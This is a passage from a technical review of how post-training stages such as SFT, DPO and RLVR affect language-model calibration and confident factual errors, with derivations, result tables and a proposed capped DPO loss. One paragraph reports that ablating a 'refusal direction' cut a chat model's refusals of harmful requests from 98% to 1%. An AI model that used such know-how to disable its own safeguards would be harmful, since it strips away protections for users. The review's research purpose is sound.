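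The label on a statement also affects whether a model openly corrects it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted errors such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. On 30 maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the error. When the researchers repeated the same statement in a user's message, the model pointed out the error in 60% of cases. The test measured open correction, not confidence, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake.

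Models do not always give their own words more weight than other people's. Chen and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which most tuned models favored a user's statement over a conflicting one from the assistant. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden from it, contrary advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) would justify. Whether a model gives more weight to its own words seems to depend on whether it has to rate an answer or choose between two conflicting ones.

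The ownership effect suggests an easy remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask there how likely the answer is to be correct. For P(True), this lowered the tuned models' average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway to the base models' 0.096. For percentages, it lowered ECE from 0.608 to 0.429, compared with 0.393 for the base models. For phrases, the tuned models' ECE ended up below the base models'.

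These gains may overstate the improvement in the models' confidence ratings. The models were far too confident on average, so any prompt change that lowered all their ratings would reduce ECE and usually the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported no AUROC, which would show whether the new prompt made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even with the answer in the user's message, the ratings for a question's four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method, instead of 100%.

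### Does it help to ask for a percentage?

*Just Ask for Calibration* made the popular recommendation to ask RLHF models for their confidence in words or numbers, because their answer probabilities were poorly calibrated. The researchers estimated those probabilities by sampling each model's answer ten times. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 by that method and 0.024 when it stated a probability along with its answer. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, its error was 0.219 with sampling, 0.201 when it gave one guess with a probability, and 0.056 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. Considering alternatives seems to reduce overconfidence in models, as it does in people.

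The results were less clear for the one open model in the study, Llama 2 70B Chat. On TriviaQA, stating a probability cut its calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071. But after a temperature adjustment to both measures, its Brier score rose from 0.156 to 0.186. Its stated probabilities were closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for judging individual answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models state their confidence less accurately than base models do. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.393 for base models, 0.549 for tuned models without the chat template and 0.608 for tuned models with it. When they used phrases instead, the figures were 0.340, 0.453 and 0.501. All of these are high. For comparison, a model that always answered "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, because only one in four of the options shown was correct.

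The two findings are compatible, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared one measure before and after tuning, while *Just Ask for Calibration* mostly compared measures within a finished model. It compared base and chat models only on the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B, which generally became less well calibrated. A chat model's stated confidence can be the best measure available to its users and still be worse than the base model's.

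The advice may not apply to smaller open models. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had a lower calibration error than P(True) on all three datasets, provided the model gave them together with its answer. In the 2026 test of six tuned models, P(True) had the lower error, with an average ECE of 0.288 compared with 0.608 for stated percentages. That test made the models rate options they hadn't chosen, which may explain part of the reversal. If an open model's token probabilities are available, it therefore makes sense to test both measures before relying on the percentage it states.

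## Why imitation keeps calibration and reward training need not

The tests on open models trace most of the rise in calibration error to the weights, but they don't explain why training changes the weights in that way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proposes an explanation, arguing that learning to predict text tends to bring a model's confidence into line with its accuracy, even for answers in full sentences, and that training on rewards gives no reason to expect the same.

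### Fifty answers to each question

Nakkiran and colleagues asked each model every question 50 times at temperature 1. A second language model, Qwen3 14B, then reduced each reply to its core answer and grouped the answers by meaning. In mathematics, a program could usually compare the final results directly. The largest group counted as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 replies as the model's confidence. If 35 replies mean Paris, 10 Lyon and 5 Marseille, the model has answered "Paris" with 70% confidence. Generating 50 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, and the researchers don't present the method as a practical tool.

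They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Every prompt, for both base and tuned models, contained five worked examples. These showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after written reasoning.

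Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, although they got far fewer answers right. Neither size nor accuracy made a visible difference to calibration, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found larger base models better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

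### Miscalibration as a missed gain

Base models train on cross-entropy loss, with no separate score for calibration. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. A low probability for that text produces a high loss, so confident errors are penalized heavily.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions and is right on only 60% of them. Splitting the answers into the largest group and all the rest, the average loss from that split is

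−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model gave the largest group 60% instead, the loss would be about 0.673. The model would only have to move some probability away from its top answer whenever its confidence is 70%, which requires no new facts. Training that reduces the loss should produce this easy change, which would remove the miscalibration.

The general version is almost as short. Let c be the confidence and a the accuracy on such a set of questions. Multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by e^t, where t is a small positive or negative number, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss changes by

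ln(1 − c + c × e^t) − a × t

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. A small negative t therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive t lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. If the two are equal, no shift lowers the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions, the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no shift of this kind lowers its expected loss. The idea builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which showed for simpler predictors that the amount such adjustments can still lower the loss bounds the calibration error from above and below. A model is therefore nearly calibrated if these adjustments can barely lower its loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a brief version of the argument, in which a single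 factor scales up every answer with above-average probability.

The theorem doesn't establish that real base models are calibrated. That would require pretraining to have found the gains, and Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds those that are easy to learn. Their argument also requires the shifts in confidence to be easy to learn, which is less obvious than it sounds because a model writes one token at a time. To lower "Paris" from 70% to 60%, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. The probability of an opening that commits it to Paris should fall by a seventh, and that of an opening that rules Paris out should rise by a third. The probability of a neutral opening such as "The" should stay the same. The model can make these changes only if it can tell, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris".

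The team has proved only weaker versions of these two steps, and it calls the whole mechanism a conjecture. If the conjecture is right, a base model should be calibrated where it can easily learn to predict its own answers from the question alone. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's answers to GSM8K questions in all three answer styles. The add-ons did worst for answers that followed written reasoning and for full sentences from the smallest model, and the calibration errors were large in the same cases. These results fit the conjecture, but they are fifteen data points from one model family and one set of questions.

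The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that the text is mostly right about them. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, because predicting the training text well on those questions means giving popular misconceptions a high probability.

### Mistral before and after preference training

RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not minimize cross-entropy loss on text, so the theory's reason to expect calibration no longer applies. But these methods do not necessarily destroy calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues write that their theory "does not preclude" a calibrated model after any of them.

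SFT uses cross-entropy loss, so the theory distinguishes it from preference training. The team compared the base model Mistral 7B with the same model after SFT and after further training with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This comparison is more informative than the GPT-4 plots because here the damage appears between SFT and the end of DPO. However, it covers only one lineage with one DPO run, and it doesn't separate examples about harmlessness from the rest of the preference data.

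Nakkiran and colleagues have changed their summary of the result. In the November 2025 abstract, they blamed "RL instruction-tuning", but in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, they wrote that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration. The newer phrase covers DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning, but it also seems to cover SFT, which did comparatively well on Mistral.

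SFT can also harm calibration. Using only SFT, He and colleagues made a Llama model overconfident on MMLU by training it to pick answers in a different task. The two results don't conflict, because low loss on a few thousand examples of one task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Training repeatedly on the same examples can also cause overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often continue training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, because accuracy is still improving, and such classifiers can be badly overconfident. Developers of base models usually watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. The argument that imitation keeps calibration depends on the loss on new questions, so it fails for any model that has started to memorize its examples, even if it was trained only by imitation.

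### Reasoning before the answer

Even without preference training, the base models lost their calibration when they reasoned in writing before answering a mathematics problem. On the competition problems, Qwen3 8B had a calibration error (a smoothed measure related to ECE) of 0.017 when it answered in a word or number, 0.031 when it answered in a sentence, and 0.203 when it reasoned first. The weights and the problems were the same in all three cases, so neither post-training nor the subject can explain the difference.

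The conjecture predicts this. Reasoning is useful because the model can't tell at the start what answer it will reach, and without knowing that, it can't adjust the answer's probability from the first token.

The base models were unexpectedly underconfident. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, 30 of the 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach different wrong ones. The most common answer is always correct, so accuracy is 100%, but confidence, the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 60%. The calibration error is therefore 0.4. Somebody who takes the majority answer may not mind this much, since it is right more often than the confidence implies.

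Reasoning can improve calibration in tuned models. On the same problems, the tuned Qwen3 8B had a calibration error of 0.947 when asked for a bare answer, 0.507 when asked for a sentence and 0.126 when asked to reason. The 0.947 is suspiciously high, because the model would have to be almost certain of answers that are almost never right. Qwen models often reasoned even when told not to, and the researchers discarded long replies to the bare-answer prompt, so that score may partly reflect which replies were left. The drop from 0.507 to 0.126 is stronger evidence that reasoning helps.

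*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found something similar in models that answer questions about images. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning always improved calibration when confidence was measured by agreement among samples. When confidence was measured by the answer's token probabilities, reasoning usually made calibration worse, in one case raising ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. The results of both studies have a plausible shared explanation. Separate chains of reasoning sometimes reach different answers, which lowers the agreement among samples. This helps correct a tuned model whose confidence was too high, but it makes a base model underconfident if its confidence was already right. Within a single chain, the answer completes what the model has just written, so its tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

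Calibration also depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. The later estimate should be better because the model has more information. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems, and the later estimate was often better. On logic problems, however, Sonnet's later estimates were worse, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models allowed more reasoning can gain confidence faster than accuracy on trick problems, though it stresses that the evidence is limited.

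A before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effects of tuning and reasoning if the tuned model can reason before answering but the base model must answer immediately. The two effects may be opposite.

### What a reward does to the odds

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why reward training *need not* preserve calibration. To see why it tends to produce overconfidence in particular, one has to look at what the training aims for. In RLHF, the language model should maximize

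average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, here called the reference. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance, and β sets how much it costs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recount, the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

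where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Their own method, DPO, aims at the same solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the formula to RLVR too, where only the source of the reward differs. Practical algorithms just approximate it, so it describes where the training is heading and not where a given run stops.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

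new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β)

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3, and A's reward is higher by 1. In the usual model of human preferences, a judge would then pick A about 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds of A rise from 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, to 2.33 × e², or about 17.2, which is a probability of 0.945. A is still right on 70% of such questions, because the change in odds adds no knowledge about them.

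Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a belief. The reference probability is the prior belief, exp(reward/β) is new evidence, and the result is the updated belief. An updated belief of 0.945 would be sensible if the judge had independent information that justified a factor of 7.4. But if the judge prefers A for the same reasons the model already leaned towards A, the update counts the same evidence twice.

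The double counting is exact in the special case where judges' preferences match the model's own probabilities, so that they pick A over B 70% of the time when the model favors A by 70 to 30. The formula then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. A single temperature setting can undo this sharpening. The setting of 2.5 that worked for Anthropic's early RLHF models would correspond to a β of two thirds, though the real β can't be inferred from this. If judges also reward fluency or an assured tone, they add reward differences unrelated to the model's original probabilities, and no single temperature can remove those.

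If the judge prefers B by the same margin, B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76. The model now usually answers B, which is right only 30% of the time, so accuracy falls along with calibration. Whether a model becomes only overconfident or also less accurate therefore depends on whether the judge prefers the answer that is more likely to be right.

In practice β can be far smaller than 0.5. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as a common value. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal solution makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Korbak and colleagues note that without any penalty, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. This concentration is the correct solution to the problem the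 developers have set, so better optimization would increase it.

### The price of committing to an answer

Users want some of this concentration. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

Always choosing the likelier answer is more accurate than choosing answers in proportion to their probabilities, as commenters on GPT-4's plots noted. In the worked example, it raises accuracy from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to 70%. The table shows how the ideal solution moves between these two strategies as the penalty weakens, with the reward gap fixed at 1.

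| β | Probability of A | Accuracy when sampling | Overconfidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.700 | 58.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.794 | 61.7% | 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.864 | 64.6% | 0.164 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 67.8% | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 70.0% | 0.300 |

Reward training makes a model give its best guess more often. This raises the accuracy of its sampled answers without teaching it new facts, but it also makes the model more overconfident, which accounts for part of its lost calibration.

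This holds even when the judge is perfectly fair. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in RLVR, and the model can't tell which of these questions are the exceptions where B is right. If it says A with probability p, its average reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Cross-entropy loss on the same questions also favors A, but it is lowest at p = 0.7. A reward can avoid the problem by scoring a separate statement of confidence, since the model can then always answer A and still report 70%.

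For short answers, developers can get both accuracy and calibration without changing the training. Software can always output a calibrated base model's most likely answer, which is right 70% of the time, and the model still gives that answer a probability of 0.7. Longer answers are harder because choosing the most likely next token at each step may not lead to the most likely meaning, and finding that meaning may take many samples. A model that already puts nearly all its probability on one meaning doesn't need those samples. The conflict between accuracy and calibration in the table is therefore more a matter of convenience and computation than a strict trade-off.

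The formula also applies to harmlessness training. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two answers earn the same reward, the ideal solution leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however small β is. A reward that only penalizes harmful text would score "Paris" and "Lyon" the same on a question about the capital of France, so it would not push the model to become surer of either. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar case, a chatbot that must never curse. One can set the probability of every text with a curse word to zero without changing the relative probabilities of all other texts.

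In theory, reward training pushes a model towards overconfidence when it rewards one answer to a factual question over another, which a reward for harmlessness alone does not do. In practice, the same weights produce both refusals and factual answers, so learning to refuse may accidentally change other answers. A judge asked about harmlessness may also favour a cautious or polished tone. We can't work out from the formula how large these side effects are, so they have to be measured.

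## Two model families measured after every training stage

Measuring what each stage of post-training adds requires copies of a model saved after every stage, which few developers release. Huang and colleagues found two model families with published copies. Lambert and colleagues trained the first, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, from Llama 3.1 by SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. The second, the chat model Zephyr, was made from Mistral 7B by SFT on 200,000 conversations, followed by DPO. Huang and colleagues asked every copy the same 22,267 trivia questions as in their test of the chat format and again counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The second-to-last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

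| Model | Average tokens in a wrong answer | Confident and right | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.6 | 6.5% | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 3.3 | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 3.5 | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 3.2 | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.2 | 13.0% | 186 | 6% | 3.15 |
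| Zephyr after SFT | 12.5 | 0.4% | 13 | 14% | 1.98 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40.9 | 15.0% | 655 | 17% | 0.70 |

In the Tülu family, confident errors rose at every training stage. SFT multiplied them by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. DPO added the most new confident errors, 363.

Most of the answers that became confident were right, however. The finished model was confident on 28% of the questions, about four times as many as the base model, and the share of its confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. Together, these changes account for the 13.5-fold rise in confident errors, but only the second is a sign of worse calibration. Some errors are also expected at this threshold, because a three-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of only 0.86. A perfectly calibrated model could get up to 14% of such answers wrong, so the rise in this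 error rate is better evidence of a problem than the final 13%.

The comparison between the base and SFT models may include a change of prompt, as it did in the format test, while the later comparisons are between successive chat models. Confident errors more than doubled during DPO, even though the judge, GPT-4o, rated answers for honesty and truthfulness as well as for helpfulness and following instructions. The RLVR result is more surprising because the training data contained only mathematics and instructions that a program could check. No reward depended on a trivia answer, yet the model's confidence in its trivia answers rose, including in the wrong ones.

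A gain in harmlessness can't explain these later increases, because Tülu 3's safety score dropped during DPO and fell a little further during RLVR, to 85.5.

### How answer length distorts the Zephyr counts

At the 0.95 threshold, SFT almost eliminated Zephyr's confident correct answers as well as its confident errors, and DPO then increased the confident errors fiftyfold. The drop after SFT may have occurred because the model had begun to reply in sentences, whose less predictable wording can pull the mean below 0.95 even if the model gives the name a high probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

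Length can also inflate the count, an effect their explanation leaves out. Suppose a model writes a 40-token reply, giving the crucial name a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 39 tokens 0.99. The geometric mean is

(0.5 × 0.99³⁹)^(1/40) ≈ 0.97

The reply counts as confident even though the model's probability was split on the only word that mattered. In a three-token answer with the other two tokens certain, the same split would give a confidence of 0.79. Zephyr's wrong answers averaged about 41 tokens after DPO, so some of its 655 confident errors may have arisen this way.

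The entropy of the first token avoids both distortions because it doesn't depend on anything after that token. It is −Σ p ln p, summed over every token that could start the reply, and an entropy of H is equivalent to a choice among e^H equally likely tokens. That equivalent number fell from about 38 to 17, 9 and then 7 in the Tülu line, and from 23 to 7 and then 2 in the Zephyr line. In both lines, the drop began with SFT and continued through every later stage.

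First-token entropy is a better guide than the Zephyr counts, but a model that starts nearly every reply with "The" has low first-token entropy however uncertain it is about the answer. The measure is more informative for Tülu 3, whose answers stayed at about three tokens, so the first token is usually part of the name. Low entropy also doesn't prove overconfidence, since a model that had learned more facts would show it too. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided the length problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning, and found that their Mistral line became significantly miscalibrated only after DPO.

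### Why DPO has no stopping point

Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss for much of the rise. The loss follows from the formula for the ideal solution of RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

In the usual model of human preferences, the chance that a judge picks one answer over another is σ(reward gap), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Both answers share the same Z, so it cancels out of the gap. What remains is β times the margin m, which measures how far training has moved the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one:

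m = ln(new / reference, preferred) − ln(new / reference, rejected)

DPO minimizes −ln σ(βm), the loss from predicting the judge's choice. Its slope is

d(loss)/dm = −β × σ(−βm) = −β / (1 + e^(βm))

The slope is negative for every finite m, so a wider margin always lowers the loss, but by less and less. With β = 0.1, the slope is −0.05 at the start, −0.027 at a margin of 10 and −0.0007 at a margin of 50.

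The SFT loss on a single example also keeps falling as the probability of the text rises, until that probability reaches 1. Across many examples, the average loss is lowest at probabilities below 1, because people continue the same text in different ways. DPO would have a similar minimum if its data recorded disagreement. If a share q of judges preferred the first answer, the average slope would be zero at βm = ln(q/(1 − q)), which is about 1 for q = 0.73. Preference datasets usually record just one verdict per pair, so q is 1 and no finite value of βm makes the slope zero.

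None of this proves that DPO makes a model more confident about unrelated facts. The margin compares two whole replies, and training can widen it by making the rejected reply less likely or by favouring a certain style. The paper's theorem concerns a training pair about a fact the model doesn't know, but almost all the test questions differed from the training data. A search for shared phrases found only one overlap between the 22,267 questions and the 3,000 pairs used in the paper's own DPO runs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO overfits its training pairs and performs poorly on prompts unlike them, which is a reason to doubt that margins carry over directly to other prompts.

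The paper's own experiments suggest only a loose link between training margins and confident errors. Huang and colleagues took a finished Mistral chat model, which made 1,615 confident errors, and trained one copy for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers. They trained another copy on 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The largest margin on the training pairs was 36.7 with UltraFeedback and only 9.0 with Anthropic's data, but confident errors rose more with Anthropic's data (to 1,718) than with UltraFeedback (to 1,630). Because Anthropic's collection mixes preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, we can't tell from this result which of them was responsible.

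The number of confident errors on the UltraFeedback pairs rose with a lower β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as one would expect from the formula for the ideal solution. The count was 1,595 with β at 0.2, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05.

### Capping the margin

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to give the loss a stopping point. They replace βm with the smaller of βm and a ceiling M. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, its slope is zero and it stops pushing. The ceiling depends on the prompt:

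M = M₀ × exp(−γ × H / ln V)

H is the starting model's first-token entropy, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are settings, equal to 3.8 and 1 in the main experiments. The ceiling falls as H rises, so that training pushes less where the starting model was unsure. If H is 0, the ceiling is 3.8. If H is 3 and the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, as Mistral's does, the ceiling is about 2.85. At that level, the loss already implies a 95% probability for the judge's choice.

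They compared the two losses on the Mistral chat model over ten epochs of the same 3,000 pairs, deliberately training for much longer than usual.

| Epoch | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Reduction | ECE, standard | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

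The paper's headline figure of 35.3% comes from the eighth epoch. After one epoch, which is how long Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3, the cap prevented 39 confident errors out of 1,630. Lambert's team had reason to stop early, because in a trial on an early version of the model, training for three epochs instead of one, with the other settings unchanged, lowered their average test score from 57.3 to 53.4. The cap therefore mainly protects against overtraining that developers already have reason to avoid.

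Epochs are a poor unit for comparing the two projects, though. Tülu 3's single epoch contained 271,409 pairs, about eleven times the 24,000 processed in eight passes over 3,000 pairs. Seeing many new pairs once may affect a model quite differently from seeing a few pairs repeatedly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cap would have prevented the rise in confident errors during Tülu 3's DPO stage.

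The cap also did not preserve calibration overall. The capped model's ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten epochs, even as its number of confident errors fell. Making the cap depend on entropy seems to add little. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed cap produced 142, and nine versions of the entropy-dependent cap produced between 138 and 143.

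The paper's tables conflict on these counts too. The base Llama 3.1 8B makes 63 confident errors in the stage-by-stage test, 38 in the main comparison and 23 in the breakdown by dataset. At epoch 3, standard DPO produces 1,890 confident errors in one table and about 2,050 in another. The direction of the effect is the same throughout, but its size is uncertain.

### An older experiment that blamed SFT

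In 2023, Zhu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about preference training. They measured the ECE of LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first generation of open models, when it predicted the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answer letter in MMLU. SFT made calibration worse, but the RLHF that followed made it hardly any worse, even after three epochs.

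The harm from SFT depended on the data and the method. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, did more harm than an equally large sample of conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. After one epoch on the volunteers' data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further epochs reversed the gain. The researchers suspect that the human data did less harm because it was more varied, which is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

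With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued, while ordinary fine-tuning made it visibly worse. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them, as the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the setting Zhu's team used for SFT requires learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

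The two studies agree about SFT, which also raised confident errors in the Tülu line. They differ on preference training, and LoRA may be the main reason. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for RLHF, with about one-twentieth of their learning rate for SFT with LoRA, so their RLHF stage may have changed the model too little to do much harm. That stage also started from a model that three epochs on Alpaca had already made overconfident, so its calibration had less room to worsen.

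The algorithms and measures also differed. Zhu's team used PPO, which scores new answers from the model during training, whereas DPO trains on fixed pairs. They reported ECE, which can stay level even as the model makes more errors with confidence above 0.95. Separating these explanations would require training the same SFT model with PPO and with DPO, each with and without LoRA, and reporting both measures, which neither team did.

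### Factual scores after each stage

A model can make confident errors more often because it has lost facts or because it has become surer of answers it would have given anyway. The accuracy figures in *The Alignment Paradox* don't show which happened, because for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, one table shows accuracy falling after tuning and another shows it rising.

Lambert and colleagues published more useful scores for Tülu 3 itself.

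| Model size and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| 70B, PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| 405B, PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 8B, TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| 70B, TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Huang's team tested the same 8-billion-parameter models. Between SFT and the end of training, their score on PopQA fell by 0.2 points, while their confident errors on a set of questions drawn largely from PopQA more than tripled. The prompts differed, but this is good evidence that the later stages made the model more confident in its errors without much loss of recall. The 70-billion-parameter model's score, however, fell by about two points during DPO. The tables contain no scores for the base models, so the effect of SFT on recall is unknown.

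The gains on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. Lambert's team used a version of the test that scores the share of probability a model gives to the true answers among those offered. If a model gives a true answer 0.6 and a false one 0.4, squaring both and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the true answer's share to 0.69. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the same sharpening that produces confident errors on other questions.

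Training the same base model differently can also lead to different recall scores. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.2 on PopQA, nine points below Tülu 3, but at 70 billion parameters the two scored almost the same, at 46.4 and 46.5. Lambert's team attributes many of the lowest scores in their comparison to models failing to follow the answer format or repeating themselves, so the gap between the smaller models doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's training erased facts.

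### Looking for the facts inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version of it, and Tülu 3 after SFT hold facts in their internal activity. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the model's internal activity at one layer and one word with the activity recorded for "The city of Paris is in France". If this made the model more likely to call the statement true, they concluded that the activity at that point carried the relevant knowledge. They repeated the test at every layer and word to map where each model holds such facts.

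The maps before and after post-training had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, which slightly inflated the correlations. Copying activity from the base model into the tuned models almost always worked, but copying it the other way often failed. The tuned models could evidently still use the base model's way of representing facts, though they had also developed new ones.

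The models' internal representation of truth also changed little with tuning. For each model, Du and colleagues took the difference between its average activity on true and on false statements and used it to classify new statements. On the tuned models, the base model's version was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than their own. The base model's representation of refusal did not transfer as well. Removing the corresponding "refusal direction" from Meta's chat model cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model left them at 95%.

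Post-training thus changed how these models represent refusal far more than how they represent truth. But the statements were about simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and a model could keep those while losing rarer ones.

On harder questions, Huang and colleagues checked where the first token of the correct answer ranked in the whole vocabulary when a tuned model made a confident error. On TriviaQA, it typically ranked fifth or sixth, so the right answer was often among the model's top candidates. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 in Qwen3 8B and 42 in Mistral 7B. Many of those errors look like gaps in knowledge, but they don't show that tuning created the gaps. The correct first token ranked top in 4.1% of the base Mistral model's few confident errors and 3.8% of the tuned model's.

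The same team converted the activity at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In Mistral 7B, confident answers settled at around layer 27 or 28 of 32, and the top token's lead over the runner-up grew sharply in the last few layers. This happened in both base and tuned models, for right and wrong answers. The researchers selected only answers that ended with high confidence, so some of the similarity comes from that selection. Confident answers in this model form through this late growth in the lead, and tuning makes it happen more often.

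Even after prolonged DPO, the model's internal activity still differed between confident correct answers and confident errors. The team trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using the activity at a single layer. At layer 24, the AUROC was 0.781 in the starting model, 0.786 after ten epochs of standard DPO and 0.807 after ten epochs with the cap. Standard DPO had made the model's outputs more overconfident without removing this internal signal. The signal is only moderately accurate, and it helps identify doubtful answers but doesn't reveal the correct ones.

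It is still unclear how training weakens the connection between this internal doubt and the output probabilities. One possible cause is a change in "entropy neurons", a small set of neurons in the last layer that scale all of a model's output scores together, much as a temperature setting does. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model and found largely the same neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, so they concluded that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons respond to actual questions, so post-training could still raise confidence by changing their inputs.

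## Training models to sound confident or warm

Judges in preference training may respond to a reply's tone as well as its content. If they prefer a confident or friendly tone, training can reward it even in replies that are wrong. Researchers have tested this by adding statements of confidence to fixed replies and checking how reward models score them. Others have trained chat models to sound warm, without using a reward model, and measured how many more factual errors the models made.

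### Scoring one reply at high and low confidence

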